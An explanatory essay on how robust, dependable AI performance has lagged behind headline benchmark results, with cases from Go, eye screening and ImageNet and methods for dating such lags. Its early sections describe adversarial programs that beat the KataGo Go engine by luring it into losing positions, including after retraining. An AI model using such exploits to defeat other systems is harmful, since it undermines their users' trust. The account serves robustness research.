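# How long robust performance has lagged behind headline AI results

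## Why a high average score does not mean dependable performance

Researchers usually measure an AI system by its average score on a standard test. This is different from robustness, which is how well the system's performance holds up when conditions get harder. In several fields, AI systems achieved high scores years before they became robust.

A Go program can play better than any human and still lose consistently to a weak opponent. KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, plays far better than the best human players, and professionals practice against it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. Their attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games, even though KataGo was searching deeply enough before each move to outplay any human. The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it gets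 KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

KataGo had earned its reputation, and it still beats opponents who play ordinary Go. But its record is an average over such opponents, and in three years of heavy public use nobody is known to have tried the kind of play that defeats it.

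### What a test score measures

Most modern AI systems learn from examples, such as photographs labeled with the right answer. Developers collect a large pool of examples and commonly split it at random into a training set and a test set. The system learns from the training set. Developers hold back the test set to check how the system does on examples it has not seen. Average accuracy is the share of test examples the system gets right.

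Testing on held-back examples guards against memorisation, since a system that had only stored its training photographs would do badly on new ones. But a random split gives the training and test sets the same cameras, clinics and kinds of patient. The test score is therefore a good estimate of accuracy on further examples from that source. With 10,000 test examples and an accuracy of 95%, the sampling error is under half a percentage point either way. Similar accuracy is not guaranteed on examples from any other source. The system may have learned a pattern that holds only in the original pool, such as one camera's colour cast, and the test set cannot expose this because the pattern holds there too.

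Screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, gives an idea of how much can change from one source to another. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google reported on a system trained on more than 128,000 photographs of the retina. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that it caught over 96% of the cases that needed a referral (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared over 93% of the rest (its specificity). Those figures matched or beat those of individual eye doctors. According to *Different fundus imaging modalities and technical factors in AI screening*, most groups at the time evaluated their systems on people in developed countries, mainly the United States.

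Established screening programmes widen the patient's pupils with drops and use a fixed table-top camera, while field workers in poorer places often point a hand-held camera at an undilated eye. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in the proportion of usable images. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied such a system in eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that several social and environmental conditions, none of them reflected in the 2016 score, affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work.

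### Four meanings of "robust"

People use the word "robust" for at least four properties:

- The system keeps its accuracy on inputs that differ from its training data for ordinary reasons, such as a new hospital, a new camera or a change in the weather. Researchers call the difference a distribution shift.
- It keeps its accuracy when somebody deliberately looks for inputs that make it fail, as the Go attacker did.
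- It works about equally well for every group of people who use it, whatever their accent, skin colour or age.
- It fails very rarely over a very large number of trials, even if every trial is ordinary.

A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. Suppose a program that reads eye photographs scores 97% on its test set and 96% at a hospital it has never seen. It handles natural variation well. But suppose nine-tenths of the test patients belong to group A, where it is right 98% of the time, and one-tenth to group B, where it is right 88% of the time. The average is still 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 88 = 97%, but patients in group B get a wrong answer six times as often. If tampering with the images can reduce accuracy to 5%, the program is also not robust to attack. Even without tampering, a 3% error rate means 30 wrong readings a day if the program sees 1,000 patients daily.

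A system can also be dependable on one narrow task and still have a low average score across a wider range of tasks. A machine that sorts one kind of bolt on one production line might err once in a million and still be useless for any other kind of bolt.

Even one of these properties can be hard to establish. After the Go attack became known, KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers. One of them won 91% of its games against a retrained KataGo with a trick that did not involve rings. The group also tried nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat those versions too, mostly with variants of the ring that human players find easy to handle. Training against a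 known attack had made KataGo robust to that attack but not to attacks in general.

### Nines and compounding failure

Engineers measure very low failure rates in nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. The unit is useful because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny as a percentage, even though it removes nine out of ten failures.

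High reliability matters most in tasks with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, steps fail independently, and any one failure ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With 20 steps at 99% each, the task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (one nine) | 12% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
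| 99% (two nines) | 82% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% (three nines) | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% (four nines) | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

By the formula, a 20-step task succeeds 99% of the time only if each step succeeds about 99.95% of the time, which allows roughly one failure in 2,000 attempts.

Both assumptions in the formula can be wrong. A system that notices and repairs half of its mistakes has an effective failure rate of 0.5% per step instead of 1%, and it finishes the 20-step task about 90% of the time. Failures also tend to cluster on particular tasks. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) ran a range of models three times on each of 161 questions about scientific images. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved around three-quarters of the questions at least once. If the chance of success had been the same on every question and independent between runs, a model with that record would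 have got all three runs right on only about 5% of the questions. The actual figures were 45% and 63%. That 18-point gap is a difference in consistency that an average over single runs would have blurred.

### Average cases and worst cases

In 2022 self-driving cars seemed stuck, while programs that wrote text and drew pictures were improving very fast. *Humans are very reliable agents* (Vance, 2022) gave an explanation that people have repeated since. Benchmarks, the standard tests of machine learning, reward average performance, but driving and many other jobs require a machine to match people's worst-case performance, which is very good.

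Vance estimates that American drivers make about one fatal decision in ten billion, which is ten nines of reliability. This assumes 100 decisions per mile and uses the US rate of about one traffic death per 100 million miles. In a similar calculation for surgery, cosmetic operations on healthy people kill about one patient in 300,000. If each operation gives the surgeon 200 chances to make a fatal mistake, surgeons make one per 60 million chances. The best figure Vance could find for a deep-learning system was 99.997%, or between four and five nines, from a project at the research group Redwood Research to make a text generator reliable.

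Standard tests could not measure such high reliability. Vance's example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, on which the top programs reach about 99.9% accuracy. A program with 99.99% accuracy (four nines) would average one mistake on that test, and a program with 99.9999% (six nines) would average 0.01 mistakes. A handful of the digits are ambiguous, which is enough to hide that difference.

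Vance presented the figures as rough estimates, and readers who commented on the post found weaknesses in them. Most bad driving decisions are not fatal, because the next decision corrects them. Drivers' reliability is also partly due to engineers, who have spent a century shaping roads and cars around human mistakes. Surgery, too, used to be much deadlier than it is now. One commenter added that misreading a digit and causing a death are different kinds of event. A driver who sees something strange ahead slows down, but an image recognition test gives no credit for that.

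The first objection changes the numbers more than the conclusion. If only one decision in a thousand could kill, the human rate would still be one fatal error in ten million, about 300 times better than Redwood's system. The objection about unlike events is more serious because it undermines any direct comparison between test error rates and road death rates. The claim about measurement still holds: a test that averages over a few thousand ordinary cases reveals almost nothing about failures that occur once in a million. Vance also suggested that each extra nine tends to take about as much engineering effort as the one before, which would matter a great deal for forecasting if it held.

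### When a person checks the output

Many uses of AI don't require even 99% reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes augmentation, where a person reviews the system's work before it takes effect, from automation, where nobody does. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants that still made many mistakes, because a bad suggestion wastes little time if the programmer rejects it. In the paper's example, an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

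If one output in ten is wrong and a reviewer catches nine out of ten errors, one output in a hundred still goes out wrong, so review raises reliability from 90% to 99%.

But this works only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake and if checking takes less work than doing the job. There can be a lot to check. The OpenClaw Foundation's ShellBench is a set of 100 everyday office-style tasks with short requests and untidy files. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reported in November that even agents running on leading models failed to complete about four in ten of them. It would help if agents could show the reviewer where mistakes were likely. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. On GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research questions, newer models were not noticeably better than older ones at rating their failures lower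 than their successes, and some were worse.

A failure count also leaves out how bad each failure is. When AI agents take actions, most of their failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, a pattern that *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calls heavy-tailed severity. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten has done little good if the one they miss deletes a company's database.

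### Why forecasters need two dates

"When will AI be able to do this?" can mean either when a system will first get an impressive score or when people will be able to rely on it under the conditions they face. The lag is the time between those two dates.

AI systems can become more accurate without becoming equally consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but say no current agent is close to that on realistic tasks. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy climbed steadily, but their combined measure of reliability, which covers consistency, tolerance of rewordings and faults, and the quality of the model's confidence ratings, rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, and barely visible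 on GAIA. The results are evidence that reliability can trail accuracy, but they don't measure how far it trails today, because newer models have come out since and two benchmarks are a narrow base.

Some weaknesses shrink quickly, so it would be a mistake to assume that every gap takes a decade to close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with its performance on a test of reading analogue clocks, where the best model scored 50.1% and people scored 90.1%. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best score on the clock test had reached 66.7% by September 2026, up from 13.3% a year earlier.

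Eye screening moved more slowly after its celebrated score in 2016. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that a deep-learning system screened patients in Thailand's national programme from December 2018 to March 2020, with 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease. By 2025, Google's system had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025). In the Thai trial, a retina specialist checked every image again as a safety measure. A health ministry that assumed machines could do the screening from 2016 would have had no reason to budget for this.

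## How to date a milestone, an ending and the time between them

Let t_C be the date when a system passed a headline threshold, such as people's average score on a standard test. Let t_R be the date when systems passed a robustness threshold and stayed above it. The lag is the time between them:

L = t_R − t_C

Suppose a program matches specialists on a standard set of X-rays in March 2016, but programs don't match them at hospitals that supplied no training data until September 2023. The lag is seven and a half years, though a different threshold or choice of hospitals could change that number. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they time relapses. *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, stresses the need to state what the event is and when observation starts and ends.

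### Choosing the two dates

The first system to cross a threshold has often had some luck, so the publication date of a headline result may be too early a date for the milestone. Suppose ten systems have a true accuracy of 89%, and each takes its own test of 1,000 questions. The chance that at least one of them scores 90% or more is about 84%. The blog post *how far behind are open models* warns about this effect, called the winner's curse, when measuring how long freely downloadable AI models take to match the best closed ones. The lag looks too long if the lucky result is the one that starts it, and too short if it is the one that ends it. Waiting for a second group to reproduce the result removes most of the luck but gives a later date.

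A laboratory's best model can also be years ahead of anything the public can use. Suppose a system reaches its headline score in a laboratory in 2015 and its robustness threshold there in 2019, and a product on sale reaches the same threshold in 2023. The lag is four years between laboratory results and eight years from laboratory to product. The longer figure includes the time spent cutting costs and winning regulators' approval. That figure may well be the one a health ministry wants, but it doesn't measure how long the technical problem took to solve.

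The robustness threshold can be a human baseline, which is people's score under the same harder conditions, or the system's own score on the ordinary test. A program that scores 70% on both sharp and blurred photographs meets the second threshold, but it is little use if people score 95% on both. A program that scores 99% on the sharp photographs and 96% on the blurred ones beats people, but it makes four times as many errors on the blurred ones. The human baseline is usually the better guide to whether anyone can rely on a system, but it is harder to get. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 tests of language models and left human scores out of its method because they are often missing or inconsistently measured.

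Robustness tests often appear years after the milestone. If a headline result dates from 2014, a robustness test appears in 2019 and a system passes it in 2022, the lag is eight years, but counting from the test's appearance gives three. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) describes a similar choice for a French register of people with immune disorders, most of them inherited. Counting from birth makes medical sense, but patients who died before diagnosis never entered the register. Counting from diagnosis avoids that distortion but answers a different question. AI researchers can do something doctors can't, which is to run old saved models on the new test and see when one would first have passed.

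Even once a test exists, researchers may run it only occasionally, which can make the lag look longer than it was. Biologists have measured the same effect in studies of laboratory worms. If they record each death at the first check after it happened, they overestimate the average lifespan by about half the interval between checks, according to *The Replica Set Method is a Robust, Accurate, and High-Throughput Approach*. With a check every three days, the error is 1.5 days. Similarly, if researchers rerun a robustness test every four years and date success to the first pass, they add about two years to the lag. It is safer to give t_R as a range, from the last failed check to the first one passed.

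### Points and years

Most robustness results are vertical gaps, meaning differences in accuracy between ordinary and harder conditions at one date. A lag is a horizontal gap, the number of years between two curves reaching the same level. Sicherl (2011), in *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, proposed the horizontal comparison as a general complement to existing methods and called it S-time-distance.

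The two gaps can behave differently. In the invented example below, the error rate on a standard test starts at 40% in year 0 and halves every two years. The error rate under harder conditions follows the same path four years later.

| Year | Standard test | Harder conditions | Vertical gap | Horizontal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 4 years |
| 6 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 4 years |
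| 8 | 97.5% | 90% | 7.5 points | 4 years |
| 10 | 98.75% | 95% | 3.75 points | 4 years |

A journalist in year 10 could fairly write that the gap had almost closed, but a hospital that needs 98.75% under the harder conditions will have to wait until year 14. The gap in percentage points shrinks because both curves are approaching 100%. Throughout, the harder conditions produce four times as many errors.

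If errors halve every *h* years and harder conditions multiply them by *k*, the horizontal gap is *h* × log₂*k* years. Here it is 2 × log₂4, or four years. If errors halved every six months, the same fourfold increase would give a gap of only one year. A field can therefore have a shorter lag than another because its errors fall faster, even if hard conditions multiply errors by the same factor in both.

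The best-documented comparison with real data on both gaps is between open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. This lag is in general capability, not robustness, but the arithmetic is the same. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and averages the horizontal gap over the scores that both kinds of model have reached. Open models were three and a half months behind on average, though the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3, and the vertical gap was 7 index points. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI put the gaps at four months and 8 points.

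Other measures give different results. *how far behind are open models* covers 17 benchmarks and measures the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold, usually set every five percentage points, and an open model doing the same. The gap was 8–10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4–6 months on public ones. It was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a single index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap peaked at nearly 10 months around December 2024 and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. The two analyses disagree about both the size of the gap and whether it is growing, although both use exact release dates. Robustness researchers rarely have such exact dates, so a lag is hard to interpret unless its author names the test and the threshold.

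### How the threshold adds years

If the error rate halves every two years, it takes about 13 years to fall from 10% to 0.1%. That is a hundredfold cut, which takes log₂100, or about 6.6, halvings.

| Errors halve every | 10% to 1% | 10% to 0.1% | 10% to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 13 years | 27 years |

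The error rate in this example falls steadily, by a factor of ten every 6.6 years, so accuracy rises from 90% to 99% in the first 6.6 years but only from 99% to 99.9% in the next 6.6. Two people who agree about every measurement can therefore disagree by more than six years about when a system became dependable, if one requires 99% accuracy and the other 99.9%.

Steady halving of the error rate is an assumption, though a natural one if each extra nine of reliability takes about as much effort as the last and effort stays constant. The error rate levels off once only errors that training can't fix remain, such as those on photographs too blurred to show what is in them.

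### Endings that hold

A system can pass a robustness threshold and then drop back below it. The Go program KataGo seemed robust once retraining stopped its original attacker from winning, but new attackers then beat it.

An ending should count only if performance stays above the threshold for a stated period, say two years, on both old and new inputs. If the condition is deliberate attack, performance should also stay above the threshold under new attacks. The ending date, t_R, is when performance first crossed the threshold and then stayed above it for the whole period. Any ending is provisional until that period is over.

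Dating an ending also requires a rule for near misses. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if its score is not statistically distinguishable from the closed model's. By that rule, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with an index score of 125 against 126. The rule is reasonable for an average over many comparisons, because small errors in both directions tend to cancel. It is riskier for a single ending that people will rely on, because a noisy test makes it easier to declare a tie, and with few enough trials almost any system is statistically indistinguishable from a perfect one.

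### Lags that have not ended

An open lag has a start but no ending yet, so only its minimum length is known. Leaving open lags out of an average makes the average too low, because long lags are the most likely to still be open.

In an invented example of five lags, three ended after 3, 4 and 6 years, and two remain open after 5 and 12 years. The finished lags average 4.3 years. Including the open ones at their present length raises the average to 6 years, which is still too low because both are getting longer.

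The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for unfinished cases in medical statistics, uses each case for as long as it was observed. All five lags lasted at least three years, and one ended at year 3, leaving 4/5. Four were still running at year 4, when one ended, leaving 3/4 of those. At year 6 only two were still running and under observation, and one ended, leaving 1/2 of those. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimate that 30% of lags last longer than six years. Using only the finished cases would give an estimate of zero.

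Alligon and colleagues measured the bias on 1,000 simulated cases in which the true median time was 25. When they dropped the unfinished cases, roughly three in ten, the median was 22.1, compared with a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 25.1.

The method assumes that every unfinished case would eventually end if somebody watched for long enough, which is wrong for a project that a company has shut down. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of stem-cell transplants in which treating patients who died as if they might still relapse gave a five-year relapse probability of 51.5% instead of the correct 31.6%. Counting abandoned AI projects as unfinished would likewise exaggerate how many become robust.

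### What worn-out and faulty tests hide

Some lags appear to be ongoing because the test can no longer measure progress. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, they call the benchmark stagnated, and a new kind of model may pull ahead again. They rated 29 of their 60 benchmarks as highly saturated.

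That count depends heavily on how much noise they assume. Their index runs from 0 to 1 and compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the expected noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 96%, the index is 0.95, which is well within the saturated range. With all 1,000 questions counted, it would be 0.23. When they counted every question across their data, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, although the ranking of benchmarks remained similar. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

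When a standard test is saturated, its scores stop rising while scores on the harder test catch up, so the shrinking vertical gap is misleading. A saturated robustness test hides late improvements. Larger tests help, and Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in benchmarks with more questions.

Errors in a test's answer key also limit the accuracy a system can appear to reach. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and a system never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the system's true error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, its measured error rate falls only from about 4.0% to 3.1%, so a tenfold improvement looks modest. Even a perfect system would score 97%. If the robustness threshold is 99%, no such system can meet it, and the lag will appear never to end.

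Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, because an earlier audit had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. Accuracy was substantially higher on the clean tasks. The agents' confidence ratings also looked better, since an agent that is confidently right appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks don't explain the agents' inconsistency.

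Akhtar and colleagues recorded quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Such problems can raise scores as well as lower them. If test questions have leaked into the training data, for example, scores are too high and a lag can appear to end early.

### Are the famous cases famous because they were slow?

People remember image recognition, speech recognition and self-driving cars partly because dependable performance took so long to follow the headlines. A task that became dependable within a year of its milestone would have given people little to write about. Averaging the famous cases may therefore overestimate the usual lag.

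The bias can be large even if nobody is looking for a dramatic story. Suppose half of all lags last two years and half last ten, for an average of six. If new lags begin at a steady rate, someone who samples those in progress today will find five long ones for every short one, and the lags in that sample will average 8.7 years. Alligon and colleagues simulated a related problem, in which cases that ended before observation began never entered the data. This removed 42% of cases and raised the estimated median from 25 to 31.3. Counting each case only from the date when observation began brought the estimate back to 24.4. That correction needs many cases with known entry dates, and it can't help if people selected cases because they already knew the lags were long.

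Three famous fields cannot show how long the lag typically is, as the objection says. The objection is weaker against the claim that long lags happen, because a single well-dated case is enough to establish that. Choosing famous fields makes the average lag too long and leaving out lags that have not yet ended makes it too short, but there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

An unbiased sample would select milestones without regard to what happened afterwards. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports published by major AI developers from 2022 to 2025, and these would make a reasonable starting list. For each benchmark, a researcher could record when a system first matched people, then fix a robustness condition and a threshold before looking at any results. The researcher would follow every case to the same closing date and keep those that had not yet met the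 threshold. Akhtar and colleagues narrowed their own list to benchmarks in regular use with up-to-date scores, but a study of lags should avoid that step because it could remove tasks that were solved quickly and forgotten. The main obstacle is missing data, because popular benchmarks seldom measure reliability, as Rabanser and colleagues point out.

Short lags probably exist. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that most robustness research studies tasks that models still find hard and so misses those they have mastered. They gave nine open models 24 versions of each question from six datasets, with changes such as new wording, different worked examples and random added text. They counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. When judging whether film reviews were positive, the models were 95–97%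 accurate and gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81–94% of reviews. If their errors had fallen at random, that share would have been 33–54%. Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

If the same pattern holds over time, models become consistent under rewording at almost the same time as they master a task, and the lag is close to zero. But the study compares tasks and models without dating either event, so it supports a short lag only indirectly. There were also exceptions. Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within a point of each other on a reading test, but one was consistent on 78% of questions and the other on 56%. Rewording is also a mild condition, and the study did not include deliberate attacks or inputs whose meaning had changed.

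AI agents provide a second candidate. Rabanser and colleagues made agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time, and separately changed the names and formats of the data the agents received. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy in both tests, but rewording the instructions still caused errors in many of the same models.

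## Image recognition on new photographs

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li released in 2009. The team gathered candidate photographs from the web, many from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and paid online workers to confirm what each showed. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog and 590 kinds of object. Programs had to name the category of photographs not used in their training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which a program's first guess matches the label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its five guesses does.

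Two results on this test became headline milestones. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and within a few years nearly all contestants used similar networks. In February 2015 He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94%, below the 5.1% they used as the human error rate, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*.

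### How good were the humans?

The widely quoted 5.1% is one person's score. Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest, tested two people for their 2015 account of it. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reports that the person who scored 5.1% practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, while the other practised on 100 and labelled 258. For 1,500 images, the sampling error is about 1.1 percentage points either way, while the machine's lead was 0.16 points.

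The scoring also had faults. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle but can't tell the kinds apart can list all five and get full marks on the top-5 measure. The top-1 measure can be too strict. A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all ImageNet categories, but only one answer counts as correct.

Shankar and colleagues spent a year on a fairer comparison. They collected the first guesses of 72 models on 40,683 photographs, 182,597 distinct guesses in all, and judged each one right or wrong. About 18% of the ImageNet photographs had more than one correct label. Their measure, multi-label accuracy, gives credit for any correct label. Five of the researchers then trained themselves on the categories, wrote a 400-page guide to the difficult distinctions, and labelled 2,000 photographs each, taking a median of 26 seconds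 per photograph.

On ImageNet, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, with an average of 95.2%. That was 3 to 9 points better than the models of early 2015. The best model in the 2020 tests scored 95.5%, so machines reached the level of the average trained person about five years after the headline. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 study of the remaining errors, puts the best models above 97%, close to the best of the five people. It also reports that nearly half of those models' supposed mistakes were not mistakes, though about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

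The five participants were not typical people, because they study ImageNet professionally. Three of them had seen the test photographs while checking labels, and those three waited six months before training to let their memories fade. The other two had never seen the photographs, and both still beat the best model, though one by only 0.2 points. The participants struggled mostly with animals. Of the ten photographs that all five got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. On the 590 object categories, the best person scored above 99% and the best model scored 95%.

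### The same test with new photographs

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, asked whether these systems would do as well on a second test built in the same way as the original. They went back to Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same years as the originals, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions the ImageNet team had used. The workers saw grids of 48 candidates and picked those that showed the category. The new test, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs, ten for each category.

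Every model did worse on the new photographs than on the old ones. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% top-1 accuracy, and the best model, from 2018, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Most models lost 11 to 14 points. In top-5 accuracy the best model fell from 96% to 90%, roughly what the 2013 contest winner scored on the old photographs (89%), so the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three possible parts. The first is sampling error, which is at most about one point with 10,000 photographs. The second is overfitting to the test, since researchers had compared models on the same photographs for years and may have kept the ones that happened to do well on them. The third is distribution shift, since the new photographs could differ from the old ones despite the effort to match them.

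If overfitting were the main cause, later models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old, because they came from more rounds of selection. They gained slightly more. Across the models, top-1 accuracy on the two tests follows a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, and the ranking of the models barely changed. This is good evidence against the kind of overfitting that grows with time. It doesn't rule out a loss that affects every model equally, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.

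The researchers who built ImageNetV2 also showed that scores depend heavily on which photographs are chosen. They recorded the share of workers who had picked each candidate photograph, and ImageNetV2 matches the original test on this measure. When they instead used the ten most-picked photographs in each category, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test and about 14 points higher than on ImageNetV2. Both new sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

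That sensitivity led Engstrom and colleagues (2020) to object, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, that the recorded shares were noisy because only about ten workers judged each photograph. A photograph that eight workers in ten picked may have reached that share by chance and have a lower true share. Because the candidate pool contained many doubtful photographs, matching on noisy shares let in images that were harder than the originals. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained.

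Another objection is that many of the new photographs have more than one valid label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to such photographs, which are more common in the new test. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) finds that about 48% of ImageNetV2 photographs have two or more labels.

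Accounting for both objections makes the drop smaller, but human scores show that some of it is real. Shankar and colleagues took half of their 2,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, and their multi-label scoring does not penalize naming a second object.

| Multi-label accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| Best model in 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
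| Average of the five people | 95.2% | 94.6% | 0.5 |
| Best person on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

People lost almost no accuracy on the new photographs, which suggests that the photographs were not simply harder. The best model made about as many errors as the average person on ImageNet but nearly twice as many on ImageNetV2.

### Bigger changes: odd angles, poorer homes and the next video frame

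ImageNetV2 is a mild test, since its makers tried to change nothing. Barbu and colleagues deliberately varied much more in *ObjectNet* (2019). They paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes and specified the object's orientation, the room and the camera angle, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. The collection has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. Models that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet. ObjectNet has some labelling problems, but Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, note that a substantial drop remains after allowing for them.

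*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries et al., 2019) tested commercial recognition services from several large technology companies on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday things in homes around the world, labeled with each household's income. The services did worse on photographs from poorer homes, and their accuracy was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso. The same kind of object can look different or appear in different surroundings from one home to another. Soap may be a bar or come in a pump bottle, and a toothbrush may be kept away from a bathroom sink.

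Image classifiers can get a video frame right and fail on a similar-looking one a fraction of a second away. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) grouped video frames with neighbours up to about 0.3 seconds away that human reviewers judged to look the same, and scored each model on its worst frame in each group. The median drop in accuracy was 16 points on one set of videos and 10 on the other. This measure is stricter than average accuracy, because a single misclassified frame in about twenty counts as a failure, but it is relevant to cars and robots, which may act on a single frame.

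### Effective robustness

A model can do better on new photographs simply because it is a better model. Taori and colleagues wanted to separate that from robustness as such. They fitted a line, like the one above, to ordinary models' scores on the standard test and on a shifted one. Effective robustness is how far a model lies above it:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts.

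Suppose model A scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on ImageNetV2, and model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both. But the line fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% for A on ImageNetV2, so A's effective robustness is +6.4 points. The line predicts 79.7% for B, so B's effective robustness is −3.7 points. B is the better choice for somebody who needs a model today, but A is the better one to study to learn which training method makes models robust.

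Recht and colleagues offered a simple explanation for why such lines appear. They assumed that each model has a skill *s*, each photograph has a difficulty *τ*, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the model's accuracy is Φ((*s* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + 1)). Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. On that scale, models' scores on one test are a straight-line function of their scores on the other. If the new photographs are harder on average but vary equally in difficulty, every model's score drops by the same amount.

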